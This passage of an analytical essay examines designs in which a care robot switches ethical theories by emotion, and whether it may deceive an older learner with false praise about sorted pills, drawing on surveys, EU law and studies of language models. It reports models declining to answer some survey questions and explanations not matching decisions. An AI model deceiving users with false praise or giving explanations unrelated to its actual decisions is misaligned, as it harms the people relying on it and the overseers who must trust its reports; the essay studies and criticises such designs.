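This is harder to dismiss as a bug given Penn State's description of the project, which says the robot was to select the action that "best conforms to the human's expectations, existing biases, and the situational context". A learner who expects flattery would then get it by design. A better remedy is to let her mood change how the robot speaks and how soon it suggests a break, but not what it tells her about the pills, so that feigning frustration would get her only sympathy and an earlier break.

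### Flickering near a threshold

A threshold causes trouble even when the readings are accurate. Suppose the robot follows the utilitarian cases above an empathy level of 0.3, and its level over four remarks is 0.28, 0.32, 0.29 and 0.31. It switches theories three times in a few minutes, although her mood has barely changed. It might tell her that the Tuesday compartment is wrong, then that it is fine, then that it is wrong again.

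Thermostats avoid this problem by using two thresholds. The robot could likewise change to the utilitarian cases only when empathy rises above 0.4, and change back only when it falls below 0.2. None of the four readings would then change the theory. But at a level of 0.3, the robot's theory would depend on whether the level was last above 0.4 or below 0.2, so a learner could get a different answer today from the one she got yesterday, with the same pills and the same mood. Fixing the theory for a whole lesson would be easier to understand, but the robot could not then react if she became upset halfway through.

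### Predicting and explaining the robot

The 2022 design is fairly easy to inspect as it stands. Six sets of cases and four situations make 24 combinations, which an inspector could read through quickly. The random draw makes testing slower. By the usual statistical standards, an inspector would need nearly 200 trials of a single combination to tell a robot that lies 60% of the time from one that lies 50% of the time.

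An emotional switch would make inspection much harder, because the robot's behaviour would also depend on its history, such as guilt built up over several lessons or cases it had added itself. Chen and colleagues want the case base to grow during use, and *Kantian one day, Consequentialist the next* suggests that a robot could "individualize its ethical reasoning" through experience. Two initially identical robots could then give two neighbours different verdicts on the same box of pills. If a robot also stored each lie that calmed a learner as a success, it would find more and more precedents for lying.

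A daughter who asks why the robot praised her mother's badly sorted pills deserves an answer. A log could record that her mother looked upset, that this raised the robot's empathy to 0.41, that the robot therefore stopped using Kantian cases, that 12 of 20 experts had allowed a lie in a similar situation, and that the random number was 0.37. I doubt this explanation would satisfy her, even though it would be complete and accurate.

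### What EU law allows

The project is American, but anyone who sold such a robot in the European Union would have to comply with the EU's AI Act. Two relevant prohibitions in the Act have applied since 2 February 2025.

The EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as data from a face or voice, so the definition covers a robot that reads a frown through its camera but not one that has the learner press a button when she is fed up. The prohibition would probably rule out the Connect Four robot in a school, but it wouldn't normally apply to a pill-sorting lesson in the learner's home. In a clinic, the designers would have to make sure the robot did not also read the nurse's face, since the clinic is the nurse's workplace.

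The Act lists emotion recognition that it doesn't prohibit as a high-risk use, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Those duties don't apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses on the list, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as some medical devices.

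The other prohibition covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation. It applies if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. The distortion can be the system's objective or only its effect, so a kind intention is no defence. Falsely praising a learner who has misplaced a heart drug comes close to this description, because she is old, the lie keeps her from correcting the box, and the harm could be fatal. A manufacturer might reply that the robot responds to frustration at any age and so doesn't exploit her age, but that would be difficult to argue for a product designed for older adults. False praise about a misplaced sweet in a practice round would not fall under the prohibition, because no significant harm is likely.

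From 2 August 2026, the Act also requires anyone who operates an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it. The learner would therefore know that the robot was watching her face for signs of frustration, and she could start faking them.

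## What laypeople and ethics experts say the robot should do

The stored cases in the 2022 design come from two surveys that the Georgia Tech and Penn State group ran in early 2020. In 2023 the group asked another 246 people about similar situations, some of which involved a robot. The answers bear on whether Kantian and utilitarian ethics often disagree about kind lies and whether the deceived person's feelings should affect which theory the robot follows, both of which emotional switching assumes.

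### Twenty-two experts and five theories

In January 2020, 100 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, answered questions about deceiving an older adult who is sorting pills and a child who is playing Connect Four. The researchers also invited 30 ethics experts, all philosophy professors who teach ethics, and 22 of them answered similar questions in February. The experts answered according to the five theories in the 2022 design and, unlike the laypeople, could choose "uncertain".

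According to *Informing a Robot Ethics Architecture through Folk and Expert Morality*, the experts judged what someone using a given framework would decide rather than give their own opinions, so a convinced utilitarian also had to judge what a Kantian would decide. The survey therefore can't show what ethics experts think a trainer should do, although the 2019 project planned to use expert consensus as one of the standards for judging its robot.

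Chen and colleagues used the answers to compare the two tasks. In one case, the older adult and the child had each made one mistake. In the other, the adult had got half the pills wrong and the child had lost five games in a row. The adult and the child were frustrated in both cases. For each framework, the table gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the task made no difference to the answers. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

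| Framework | One mistake each | Serious failure |
|---|---|---|
| Folk morality | 0.0553 | 0.0000 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.2188 | 0.002 |
| Kantian ethics | 0.0625 | 0.0323 |
| Social justice theory | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Ethics of care | 0.03125 | 0.001 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.125 | 0.0078 |

When there was one mistake in each task, only the ethics of care was significantly stricter about the pills than about the game. After serious failure, every framework except social justice theory was significantly stricter about the pills.

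The first of these results depends on a single expert. The test excludes experts who gave the same answer for both tasks. If the task made no difference, the probability that the answers of the six remaining experts would all differ in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.03125, which is the p-value for the ethics of care. For five experts, it is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, which is the p-value for Kantian ethics. So the survey gives no good reason to think that the two theories treat small mistakes differently.

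The results for serious failure are stronger, but running six tests raises the chance of a false positive. A common correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0083 here. The results for folk morality, utilitarianism, the ethics of care and virtue ethics remain significant at that threshold, but the result for Kantian ethics does not.

The comparison also uses fewer experts than the full panel. Chen and colleagues left out "uncertain" answers, which made up 22% of answers about pills and 38% of answers about the game. The comparison includes only experts who gave a definite answer for both tasks. If those percentages are typical, each framework's result comes from between nine and 14 people.

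### How often a switch would matter

An emotional arbiter matters only when two frameworks disagree about the same task, whereas the tests above compare two tasks under the same framework. The tests do suggest that Kantian and utilitarian ethics move in the same direction, since both became stricter when the badly performed task involved medicine. Chen and colleagues conclude that most of the frameworks were conservative about deceiving an older adult who had sorted half the pills wrongly. If both theories forbid the lie, the robot tells the truth whatever its level of empathy.

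The number of experts who said yes under each framework doesn't show how many think the frameworks conflict. Suppose that 4 of 20 experts think utilitarianism allows false praise, and 2 of 20 think Kantian ethics does. If the two are among the four, only two experts (10%) think the theories conflict. If they are different people, six (30%) do. The group asked each expert about several frameworks, so it should be able to calculate the true figure from its existing answers, which would have been useful to do before anyone designed a switch.

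The "uncertain" answers would also be useful to a robot. If 11 experts say that a framework allows a lie and 11 say that it doesn't, the stored probability is 50%. It is also 50% if seven say yes, seven say no and eight are uncertain, because the calculation leaves out the uncertain answers. But in the second case, over a third of the experts couldn't tell what the framework implies, which is a good reason for the robot to ask a person instead of drawing a random number.

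### Three surveys with a human or a robot

Borenstein and colleagues explain that the first surveys concerned people who deceive other people. To find out whether people give the same answers about robots, Cruz and colleagues ran three online surveys in January and February 2023. The first described a human deceiver, the second described a robot, and the third described a robot and added videos. Each went to 100 Americans, and the researchers kept 86, 82 and 78 responses after removing those that were incomplete or didn't follow the instructions.

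Every respondent considered four situations: pill sorting with a 70-year-old, Connect Four with a child, Connect Four with a 70-year-old, and a swimming lesson. In the swimming lesson, the teacher promises to catch a child who jumps into the deep end, but doesn't intend to. The third survey had no video of this because the researchers did not want to put a child at risk. The table shows the share of answers that opposed deception.

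| Situation | Human, text | Robot, text | Robot, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill sorting, 70-year-old | 76% | 86% | 77% |
| Swimming, child | 71% | 82% | 67% (text only) |
| Connect Four, 70-year-old | 38% | 40% | 48% |
| Connect Four, child | 29% | 49% | 49% |

These percentages are of answers, and each person gave several. The 86 people in the first survey gave 613 answers about pills, or about seven each, because the questions varied the learner's mood and performance. Each person also gave about three answers about each game. Cruz and colleagues pooled the answers and tested whether the split differed from 50–50, using a test that assumes every answer is independent. But one person's answers probably aren't independent, since someone who thinks lying about medicine is wrong is likely to say so each time.

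This problem doesn't undermine the opposition to lying about pills, because 76% would be well above half even if each of the 86 people counted only once. The results for the games are less certain. Cruz and colleagues found that people accepted a robot deceiving a 70-year-old at Connect Four in 60% of 246 answers, significantly more than half. If everyone had given the same answer three times, there would be only 82 independent answers, and the result would miss the researchers' own threshold for significance. The effective number of independent answers is probably somewhere between 82 and 246.

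Cruz and colleagues also conclude that people judge deception by a robot much as they judge deception by a human. The results for the child's game don't fit this conclusion well. Respondents accepted the deception in 71% of answers when the other player was human, compared with 51% when it was a robot. That gap is hard to explain by chance, even when counting people instead of answers. It is also a problem for the 2022 design, because a robot that took its probabilities from the 2020 surveys might let children win more often than people want a robot to.

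The effect of the videos is harder to judge. The paper reports that 62% rejected deception in the games on video, compared with 37% in each of the text surveys, but its own counts give 49% for the video, 45% for the robot in text and 33% for the human in text. The second and third groups both read about the swimming lesson without seeing a video of it, yet opposition was 82% in one group and 67% in the other. The videos of the other situations may have influenced the third group, or the two groups may just have had different views. Either way, results in these surveys can differ by 15 points without a video of the situation.

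### Calm and frustrated learners

The most important comparison for emotional switching is between a calm learner and a frustrated one. Cruz and colleagues did not test it directly, but they published enough counts to reconstruct it. For calm and frustrated learners separately, they reported how many people accepted deception for both children and older adults, for only one of these groups, or for neither. Adding the relevant counts gives the share who accepted deception for learners in each mood. The figures below are for learners who were performing well, and the arrows run from calm to frustrated.

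| Situation | Human, text | Robot, text | Robot, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill sorting, 70-year-old | 27% → 28% | 16% → 23% | 24% → 41% |
| Swimming, child | 49% → 28% | 39% → 15% | 44% → 31% (text only) |
| Connect Four, 70-year-old | 62% → 61% | 51% → 63% | 44% → 54% |
| Connect Four, child | 69% → 69% | 46% → 48% | 47% → 45% |

The learner's frustration made no difference to whether people thought a human trainer should lie about pills, but it made them somewhat more tolerant of a robot that did. The largest increase was in the video survey, where the number who accepted false praise rose from 19 to 32 of 78. This would be statistically significant unless most of the 19 who accepted the lie for a calm learner rejected it for a frustrated one, which seems unlikely. People who watch an old man become upset over his pills may feel more sympathy than people who read about it.

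In the swimming lesson, frustration had the opposite effect in all three surveys. People were much less willing to deceive an upset child than a calm one, presumably because a frightened child who jumps into deep water is more likely to panic. An arbiter that relaxed its rule against lying whenever a learner was upset would follow public opinion about the robot and the pills, but go against it in the swimming lesson.

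The increases for pills also make little practical difference if the robot follows the majority. Most people opposed false praise in every survey, whether the learner was calm or frustrated. Frustration made people more willing to accept the lie, but poor performance made them less willing, so the two effects oppose each other when a learner is upset because she keeps making mistakes. When a frustrated learner was doing badly, acceptance fell from 28% to 18% for the human trainer, from 23% to 12% for the robot in text and from 41% to 35% for the robot on video.

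Frustration changed the majority's answer in only one of the 12 comparisons. That was in the video survey, where 44% accepted a robot that deceived a calm 70-year-old at Connect Four and 54% accepted it if the person was upset, a difference of eight people out of 78. Nobody planned these comparisons in advance, so the smaller differences could easily be chance. A new survey of several hundred people, designed to compare the two moods, would be cheap and much more informative.

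### The reasons people gave

The respondents also explained their answers in their own words. In the pill-sorting explanations from all three surveys, Cruz and colleagues found one mention of a calm learner and none of a frustrated one. Respondents mentioned mood more often for swimming, where ten people in the first survey noted that the child was calm.

People's explanations are an imperfect guide to what influenced them, and the reconstructed figures suggest that frustration affected some answers about pills even though nobody mentioned it. The categories are also somewhat rough, since two analysts initially disagreed about how to sort a quarter of the explanations, and the researchers had to discard a third of those about pills in the video survey. Still, if frustration had been the main consideration, someone would probably have said so.

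Opponents of the lie cited danger more often than they objected to lying itself. Among people who rejected all false encouragement about pills, 48% in the first survey, 61% in the second and 65% in the third said that it could lead to serious harm or death. In the first survey, 24% said that lying is wrong, and in the second, 38% said that a robot must always tell the truth. In the third, only 4% said that robots should never lie to humans.

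So these people mostly reached the Kantian verdict for consequentialist reasons. This fits the earlier calculation, where a utilitarian trainer tells the truth if a wrong pill is dangerous enough. A robot could reproduce most of these answers using one ethical theory and a reasonable estimate of the harm.

Some other objections also concerned results. In the video survey, 24% said the older adult would not learn the task if the trainer lied. In the robot surveys, 16% and 9% thought the lie was unhelpful or unnecessary. Perhaps some of them had truthful encouragement in mind.

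Views about the games were more mixed. People who accepted some deception there said that nothing serious was at stake, or that it would keep the other player happy and engaged. Among those who rejected it completely, some thought that losing on purpose would patronize a 70-year-old, and others thought that a child has to learn to lose. This last objection is also about consequences, although the harm would appear years later.

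### The dispute over kind lies

Researchers in robot ethics disagree about whether a robot should ever deceive someone for that person's benefit. According to Cruz and colleagues, Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey hold that deception by robots is never acceptable. That may overstate their position, since their argument concerns the harm to deceived people and to society. Chen and colleagues mention one such harm in their paper on the architecture. People may trust a robot too much and let it make decisions it is not qualified to make. For example, a learner might stop asking her pharmacist to check her pills after a robot tells her they are in order.

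Others want to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable deception. Jaeeun Shim and Ronald Arkin classified situations where it might be appropriate, and argued that a robot may deceive a person if doing so benefits their overall relationship. John Danaher proposed rules of thumb for when to allow it, and Andreas Matthias wrote guidelines for healthcare.

The closest evidence that a well-meant lie can help someone through a tedious exercise is probably an experiment that Cruz and colleagues cite. A rehabilitation system understated how much effort patients were making, and they tried harder and had better results. But the patients did not know that the system was deceiving them. In most studies, people who find out that a robot has deceived them trust it less and are less keen to deal with it again.

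A pill-sorting robot would have trouble hiding its false praise. It meets the same learner every week, and a nurse or a daughter could look in the organizer and find the mistakes it had praised. The learner would then have reason to doubt all of the robot's earlier praise, including the praise she had earned. Shim and Arkin's test of overall benefit would have to include this risk, which makes the lie look like a poor choice even if it has the intended effect that day.

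What a robot lies about also matters to people. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* reports a study in which nearly 500 participants judged Danaher's three kinds of robot deception. A robot can deceive people about the outside world, about abilities or feelings it appears to have, or about abilities it conceals. Participants were more favourable to a lie about the world that spared a patient emotional pain, and disapproved most of a cleaning robot that secretly filmed people.

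The robot in the pill-sorting lesson could deceive the learner in all three ways. Telling her that wrongly sorted pills are in order would be a lie about the world. A happy gesture could suggest a feeling that the robot doesn't have, and reading her face without telling her would conceal an ability. The study's more favourable results for kind lies don't make false praise acceptable here, because a lie that spares someone pain may leave her no worse off, but false praise would leave a wrong pill in the box.

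### What language models recommended in 2023

Rogers and colleagues compared the 82 people in the second survey with six large language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard, Claude, Llama 2 and Coral. In October 2023 they gave each model each situation once, in a separate conversation.

Every model that answered agreed with most people that a robot should not give false information about pills. In the games, people often accepted the robot playing badly so that the other player could win, but the models other than GPT-4 generally rejected this, citing fair play and the rules. Claude answered the questions about the older adult's pills but refused those about the child's swimming lesson. Coral declined to answer any questions, on the grounds that it had no personal opinions.

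GPT-4 matched the human majority most often. It differed in only two cases, both about whether a robot should lose on purpose after a child makes a poor move. GPT-4 recommended losing, while 54% of people opposed it if the child was calm and 52% if the child was frustrated. Counting these as errors is harsh, since nearly half of the respondents agreed with GPT-4. A single answer can't represent a split of 52 to 48, so it would be better to ask a model many times and check whether its answers divide roughly as people's do.

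All six models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The agreement about pills is weak evidence of how well the models reasoned, because a program with the single rule "never give false information about medicine" would have given the same answer as most people.

### Whose answers should count

Even a perfect survey of opinion wouldn't show whether the majority is right. In an example from *A Robot Ethics Dilemma*, most drivers may exceed the speed limit and think it acceptable, but that doesn't make it ethical. Popular views may also differ between cultures and change over time, so a robot that relies on cases from 2020 could become outdated.

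The group admits that teaching ethics as a philosophy professor is an imperfect test of moral expertise, and that such professors may know little about how people interact with robots. It suggests looking for acts that both laypeople and experts support, since these are more likely to be right. This is sensible, though agreement is weaker evidence if laypeople and experts share the same prejudice. When a box of pills has been badly sorted, both surveys point towards telling the truth, so the robot could decide without consulting an emotion. Disagreement would remain mostly in the games, where a mistake does little harm.

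None of the surveys targeted the people whom the robot would deceive. The 2023 respondents were about 40 on average, while the learner in the story is 70. Older adults who have struggled with a pill organizer might find false praise insulting, or they might welcome it more than a 40-year-old would expect. *A Robot Ethics Dilemma* acknowledges that some people prefer comfort to honesty. The robot could ask the learner before the first lesson how she wants to hear about her mistakes, and her answer should count for more than the survey respondents' opinions.

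## Other ways to settle a conflict between frameworks

Emotional switching is one of several procedures researchers have proposed for a machine whose moral theories disagree. Others rank the theories, choose between them based on what is at stake, add emotion to a weighted sum, or give each theory influence in proportion to how likely it is to be right. The pill-sorting robot could use any of these, and whether it lies can depend on which one the designer picks.

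### One choice, four arbiters

Suppose the learner has misplaced a vitamin and is frustrated. The designer's credence, or degree of belief, is 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in Kantian ethics. With invented numbers, the two theories score the robot's options like this:

| Option | Utilitarian score | Kantian score |
|---|---|---|
| False praise | +5 | −10 |
| The truth | +2 | 0 |

Four arbiters would handle the choice as follows:

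- **Expected choiceworthiness** multiplies each score by the credence in that theory and adds the results. False praise gets (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × −10) = −1, and the truth gets (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 0) = 1.2. The robot tells the truth.
- **The most credible theory** is utilitarianism, which favours false praise by 5 to 2. The robot lies.
- **A duty filter** removes whatever the Kantian theory forbids and picks the best remaining option by its results. The robot tells the truth.
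- **An emotional switch**, set to follow utilitarianism when the learner is frustrated and Kant when she is calm, picks false praise. The robot lies.

The arbiters also respond to different changes in the case. Each row below changes one thing and leaves the rest as it was.

| Change | Expected choiceworthiness | Most credible theory | Duty filter | Emotional switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Truth | Praise | Truth | Praise |
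| The learner is calm | Truth | Praise | Truth | Truth |
| Credence is 0.4 utilitarian, 0.6 Kantian | Truth | Truth | Truth | Praise |
| Credence is 0.8 utilitarian, 0.2 Kantian | Praise | Praise | Truth | Praise |
| The pill is a heart drug, so the utilitarian score for praise is −20 | Truth | Truth | Truth | Truth |

Only the emotional switch gives a different answer when the learner's mood changes but the scores don't. It also doesn't depend on how confident the designer is in each theory, so a designer who was 95% sure that Kant was right would still build a robot that lies to frustrated people. This is odd, because uncertainty about which theory is right was the best reason for giving the robot more than one.

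If the options included truthful encouragement, with a utilitarian score of +6 and a Kantian score of 0, all four arbiters would choose it.

### Rules first, then results

Arkin's ethical governor, which blocks unlawful attacks by his armed robot, is a duty filter of this kind. He and his colleagues built a prototype for a simulated unmanned aircraft. Before an attack, the software works through these steps:

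1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It compares the statements with prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules for that mission. A single violation stops the attack.
3. It checks whether any rule requires the attack. If none does, the aircraft holds its fire.
4. It searches the available weapons and release positions for an effective attack that does as little harm as possible to civilians and buildings.
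5. It compares the remaining harm with a limit that depends on the target's military importance, on a scale from 1 to 5. At level 1 the limit is no collateral damage at all, and at level 5 even high damage is permissible.

In one simulation, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The rule protecting cultural landmarks stopped the attack, so the software never compared the harm with the military gain. In another simulation, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The rules protected the hospital absolutely, but the software weighed the risk to the taxi's passengers in a utilitarian calculation. It found a position from which a bomb would miss both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

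These simulations show that the software follows its steps in order. They provide little evidence about whether it would protect civilians in a real war, because the designers invented the weapon data and the limits on harm, and assumed that the robot could identify its targets accurately.

In the pill-sorting lesson, a similar filter could forbid the robot from saying that a wrong box is right and require it to point out dangerous mistakes. The robot could then choose the permitted remark most likely to keep the learner practising. Her frustration could still affect that choice.

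The governor also has a safe default that a robot trainer lacks. When the rules permit no attack, the aircraft doesn't fire. The trainer might promise a learner not to tell her daughter about mistakes, then see a dangerous one that the learner refuses to correct. A rule about promises could forbid telling the daughter, and a rule about safety could forbid staying silent. Because silence isn't safe here, the designer has to rank the two rules in advance.

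Arkin has also argued for keeping some emotions out of robots. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he counts it as an advantage that designers can build robots "without emotions that cloud their judgment". He cites a US Army report on troops in Iraq, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated noncombatants. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels.

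The 2019 proposal is hard to reconcile with this argument, because an emotional switch could loosen a rule when emotions are strong, as anger did among the soldiers. Empathy is a kinder emotion than anger, but a switch driven by empathy could still leave the learner with the wrong pill.

### Switching by what is at stake

A robot can switch between ethical theories without using emotions. In 2008 Morteza Dehghani and colleagues presented MoralDM, a program that models how people make moral decisions. It checks whether a choice involves a "sacred" value, such as human life, that people refuse to trade for ordinary benefits. If so, the program reasons from duty and avoids the act that would violate the value. Otherwise it compares the outcomes. It also draws on similar cases it has already solved. Dehghani and colleagues reported that the program could reproduce results from psychological experiments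 and improved as it accumulated examples.

If the designer listed the learner's life as sacred, the robot would follow duty when a heart drug was involved and consider false praise only for a mistake like a misplaced sweet. This matches the group's 2023 surveys, in which respondents' most common objection to lying about pills was the danger. An inspector could also read the list of sacred values, and a sigh from the learner couldn't change which ethical theory the robot followed.

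Deciding when a sacred value is at stake is difficult. Almost any pill could kill someone in unusual circumstances. If a one-in-a-million risk counts, the robot will reason from duty in every lesson, and if it doesn't, the designer needs a threshold, which amounts to trading off the sacred value. A list of values also can't explain the trolley cases by itself. Human life is at stake both at the switch and on the footbridge, yet most people judge the two cases differently. A program that copies their judgments must represent how the act causes the death as well as what it puts at risk.

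### Emotion as one term in a sum

Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, in *Moral Coppélia*, blend reasoning and emotion instead of switching between theories. Their program scores each action with a weighted sum:

Expected satisfaction = (w₁ × morality) + (w₂ × expected utility) + (w₃ × expected emotional state)

- Morality measures how well the action serves four principles of medical ethics. In increasing order of importance, these are justice, doing good, avoiding harm and respecting autonomy.
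- Expected utility measures how well the action serves the program's own goals.
- Expected emotional state is higher the closer the action would bring the program's simulated emotions to the levels it aims for.
- w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights.

The morality term accounts for an objection to false praise that a simpler sum could miss. Pontier and colleagues calculate autonomy by multiplying freedom from interference by the ability to make a meaningful choice. That ability is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1, for information, cognitive functioning and reflection. Suppose the learner scores 0.9 for information, 0.8 for cognitive functioning and 0.5 for reflection, which gives 0.36. If false praise cuts her information score to 0.3, the product falls to 0.12, and she loses two-thirds of her autonomy even though nobody has forced her to do anything. The program based on Kant's humanity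 formula permitted the same lie because practice would benefit her, so this sum comes closer to the Kantian objection than that program did.

The emotional term lets the program reproduce the usual answers to the trolley and footbridge cases, but this is a weak test because a designer could easily find an emotional weight that produces them. Suppose that in both cases acting scores 0.6 higher on morality because it saves the five, but lowers the expected emotional state by 0.1 at the switch and 0.9 on the bridge. If these are the only two terms and their weights add up to 1, any emotional weight between about 40% and 86% gives the usual answers.

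The other tests are more informative. The program reached the same conclusions as expert ethicists in six real medical cases, and it also agreed with Dutch medical courts. Pontier and colleagues ran the six cases before adding emotion to the program, so it didn't need emotion to match the experts, although six cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. They added emotion because critics said that purely rational models don't describe the choices people actually make.

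Pontier and colleagues' largest test involved 153 people, who estimated how likely they were to make a criminal choice in four scenarios. The researchers tuned the program on half of the sample, then used it to predict the other half's answers. The full model predicted them better than models that used only morality, only rational choice or only emotion. This is decent evidence that feelings help explain what people do. But we can't learn what a care robot should do from a program that accurately predicts when someone would commit a crime.

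The sum also counts the program's own simulated feelings. If the robot predicted that the learner's tears would move it away from its preferred emotional state, it would have a reason to praise her to protect that state. A designer could remove this reason by counting the learner's feelings instead of the robot's, and a utilitarian score would already include hers.

LIDA, a computer model of human cognition, would let rules and feelings compete more directly. In 2010, Wendell Wallach, Stan Franklin and Colin Allen explored how it could make moral decisions. In LIDA, pieces of information compete for attention, and feelings affect which ones get it. One process can propose an action, and others can support it or object. In the pill-sorting lesson, the learner's tears might prompt a proposal to praise her, a rule against lying might prompt an objection, and a memory of last week's wrong pill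 might strengthen that objection.

This arrangement has an advantage over an emotional switch, because a feeling supports or opposes a particular action without replacing the whole theory. But the robot could lie merely because it didn't notice the memory of the wrong pill in time. Wallach, Franklin and Allen offered a design and an argument for it, but no test results to compare with those of *Moral Coppélia*.

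### Learning how to balance duties

Ross's theory gives an agent several duties but no formula for weighing them. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen tried to learn the weighting from examples in MedEthEx, a prototype adviser on medical ethics. According to Pontier and colleagues, the system learns rules from cases with a known correct answer and applies them to new cases.

The Andersons' work supports the rule that a carer should challenge a patient's risky decision only if the patient isn't capable of a fully autonomous choice and accepting the decision would either harm her or deprive her of a large benefit. Irrational fear of an operation, for example, can undermine autonomy. If a false belief can also undermine it, the rule covers a learner who closes her pill organizer, wrongly believing that every pill is in place. The robot should then correct her, because her decision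 is based on false information and a wrong pill could harm her.

A robot with such a rule could apply it to situations nobody had described, unlike one that looks up the nearest stored case. For example, it could protect the learner's husband even if every training case concerned a person living alone. People can also read the rule and dispute it. Marcello Guarini instead trained a neural network on moral cases, but Pontier and colleagues object that the network has no explicit representation with which to reflect on its judgements.

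The method still depends on experts agreeing on the training cases. In the group's 2020 survey, experts often couldn't say what a given theory implied about the child's game, so there would be few agreed answers to learn from. Wallach, Franklin and Allen also considered the Andersons' model too rudimentary for the complexity of human decisions. That matters less for a robot with one narrow task, which may need only a short rule about when to correct someone's pills.

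### Giving each theory a fair say

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty ask how to act when you don't know which moral theory is right. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) turns some of their answers into training methods for software agents. To maximize expected choiceworthiness, the designer can use as the agent's reward the sum of the theories' scores, each weighted by the credence in that theory. The designer can set the credences or take them from a survey of the people affected.

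The result of expected choiceworthiness depends on the size of the scores. In the four-arbiter example, it favors telling the truth only because the Kantian penalty for lying is 10. With any penalty below 4.5, it would favor false praise. Nobody knows how many units of happiness a lie is worth to a Kantian, and there may be no common scale. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore look for methods that give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever the size of its scores.

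In Nash voting, each theory gets its own software agent, and all the agents have the same budget of votes to cast over a series of decisions. The arbiter multiplies each agent's votes by the credence in its theory and carries out the action with the highest total. In a single decision about false praise, each agent would cast all its votes, and the utilitarian agent would win by 0.6 to 0.4. If the lesson also included a decision that the Kantian agent had no preference about, that agent could save all its votes for the one about false praise. A utilitarian agent that split its votes evenly between the two decisions would then have only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 against 0.4, and the robot would tell the truth.

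The utilitarian agent could respond by moving votes back to the lie, so the outcome may never settle. Ecoffet and Lehman often had difficulty reaching a stable result. They also point out that agents may use as many votes on a trivial decision as on a grave one, and that an option that is every theory's second choice can't win, even if it is the best compromise.

Their other method, variance voting, calculates the votes from the scores, which prevents tactical voting. For each theory, the software subtracts the average score of the options and divides by how much the scores typically vary. In the example, the utilitarian scores of 5 and 2 become +1 and −1, and the Kantian scores of −10 and 0 become −1 and +1. The weighted totals are:

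- False praise: (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × −1) = 0.2
- Truth: (0.6 × −1) + (0.4 × 1) = −0.2

The robot lies. With two options and only one kind of decision, variance voting always picks the option favored by the more credible theory, as long as each theory has a preference. This changes when the robot faces several kinds of decision, because Ecoffet and Lehman average the variation over all the situations it meets. Suppose only one decision in four involves honesty, and the Kantian theory scores both options equally in the other three, while the utilitarian scores differ by 3 points in all four. The Kantian votes on the lie then double to −2 and +2. False praise gets 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and the truth gets 0.2, so the robot is honest. This seems a reasonable way to give a theory more influence over the decisions where its preferences are strongest.

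Under variance voting, adding an option the robot would never choose can also change its decision. Suppose the single decision gains a third option, mocking the learner, with a utilitarian score of −20 and a Kantian score of −10. Mocking her is so bad by utilitarian standards that the gap between praise and truth becomes small by comparison. The totals become about 0.2 for praise and 0.9 for truth, so the robot switches from lying to honesty. Some fault of this sort is hard to avoid. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, a non-random voting system can't meet both of two modest requirements unless one voter always decides. It must not choose an option that every voter likes less than another, and adding an irrelevant option must not change which of the others wins.

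Ecoffet and Lehman trained their agents in simple grid worlds based on trolley problems. They report that uncertainty between theories can curb the extreme behaviour that comes from following only one. Grid worlds are very different from a training room, but these methods do respond to uncertainty about which theory is right. The learner's frustration is evidence about how much the truth will hurt her, not about whether utilitarianism is true.

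### Language models that change their reasons

Large language models seem to switch between ethical theories without a separate arbiter. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models 640 trolley problems about a self-driving car with failed brakes. The models chose which of two groups to save and explained why. Another model sorted the explanations into 16 kinds of reason, eight consequentialist and eight deontological.

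Every model gave more deontological reasons when the groups were equal in size and more consequentialist ones when they weren't. The contrast was larger in more capable models. This resembles framework switching, but a single theory could produce the same pattern. A utilitarian who wants to save as many people as possible can't cite that reason when each group contains one person, so she would have to give a different one. The classification of reasons is also debatable. Samway and colleagues count saving the vulnerable as deontological, though many consequentialists would give extra weight to people who are badly off.

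The order of reasoning and decision also mattered. When the models reasoned first, about 53% of their reasons were consequentialist, compared with about 62% when they decided first and explained afterwards. Yet they saved fewer people when they decided first, achieving about 64% of the possible gain in lives, compared with 79% when they reasoned first. If a language model ran the pill-sorting robot and a daughter later asked why it had praised her mother, the reason it gave might have little to do with the decision.

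Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested something closer to an emotional switch. They rewrote 302 dilemmas, in which someone could break a moral rule for a good purpose, in up to three ways. One version stated the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, with details such as "terrified screams", and a third replaced strangers with family or other loved ones. They then compared how 22 language models answered the original and rewritten dilemmas.

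Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, stating the benefits had the largest effect, followed by vivid suffering and then closeness. The order was reversed in a survey of 132 people, where closeness raised willingness to break the rule by 12 points, vivid suffering by 11 and stated benefits by 8.

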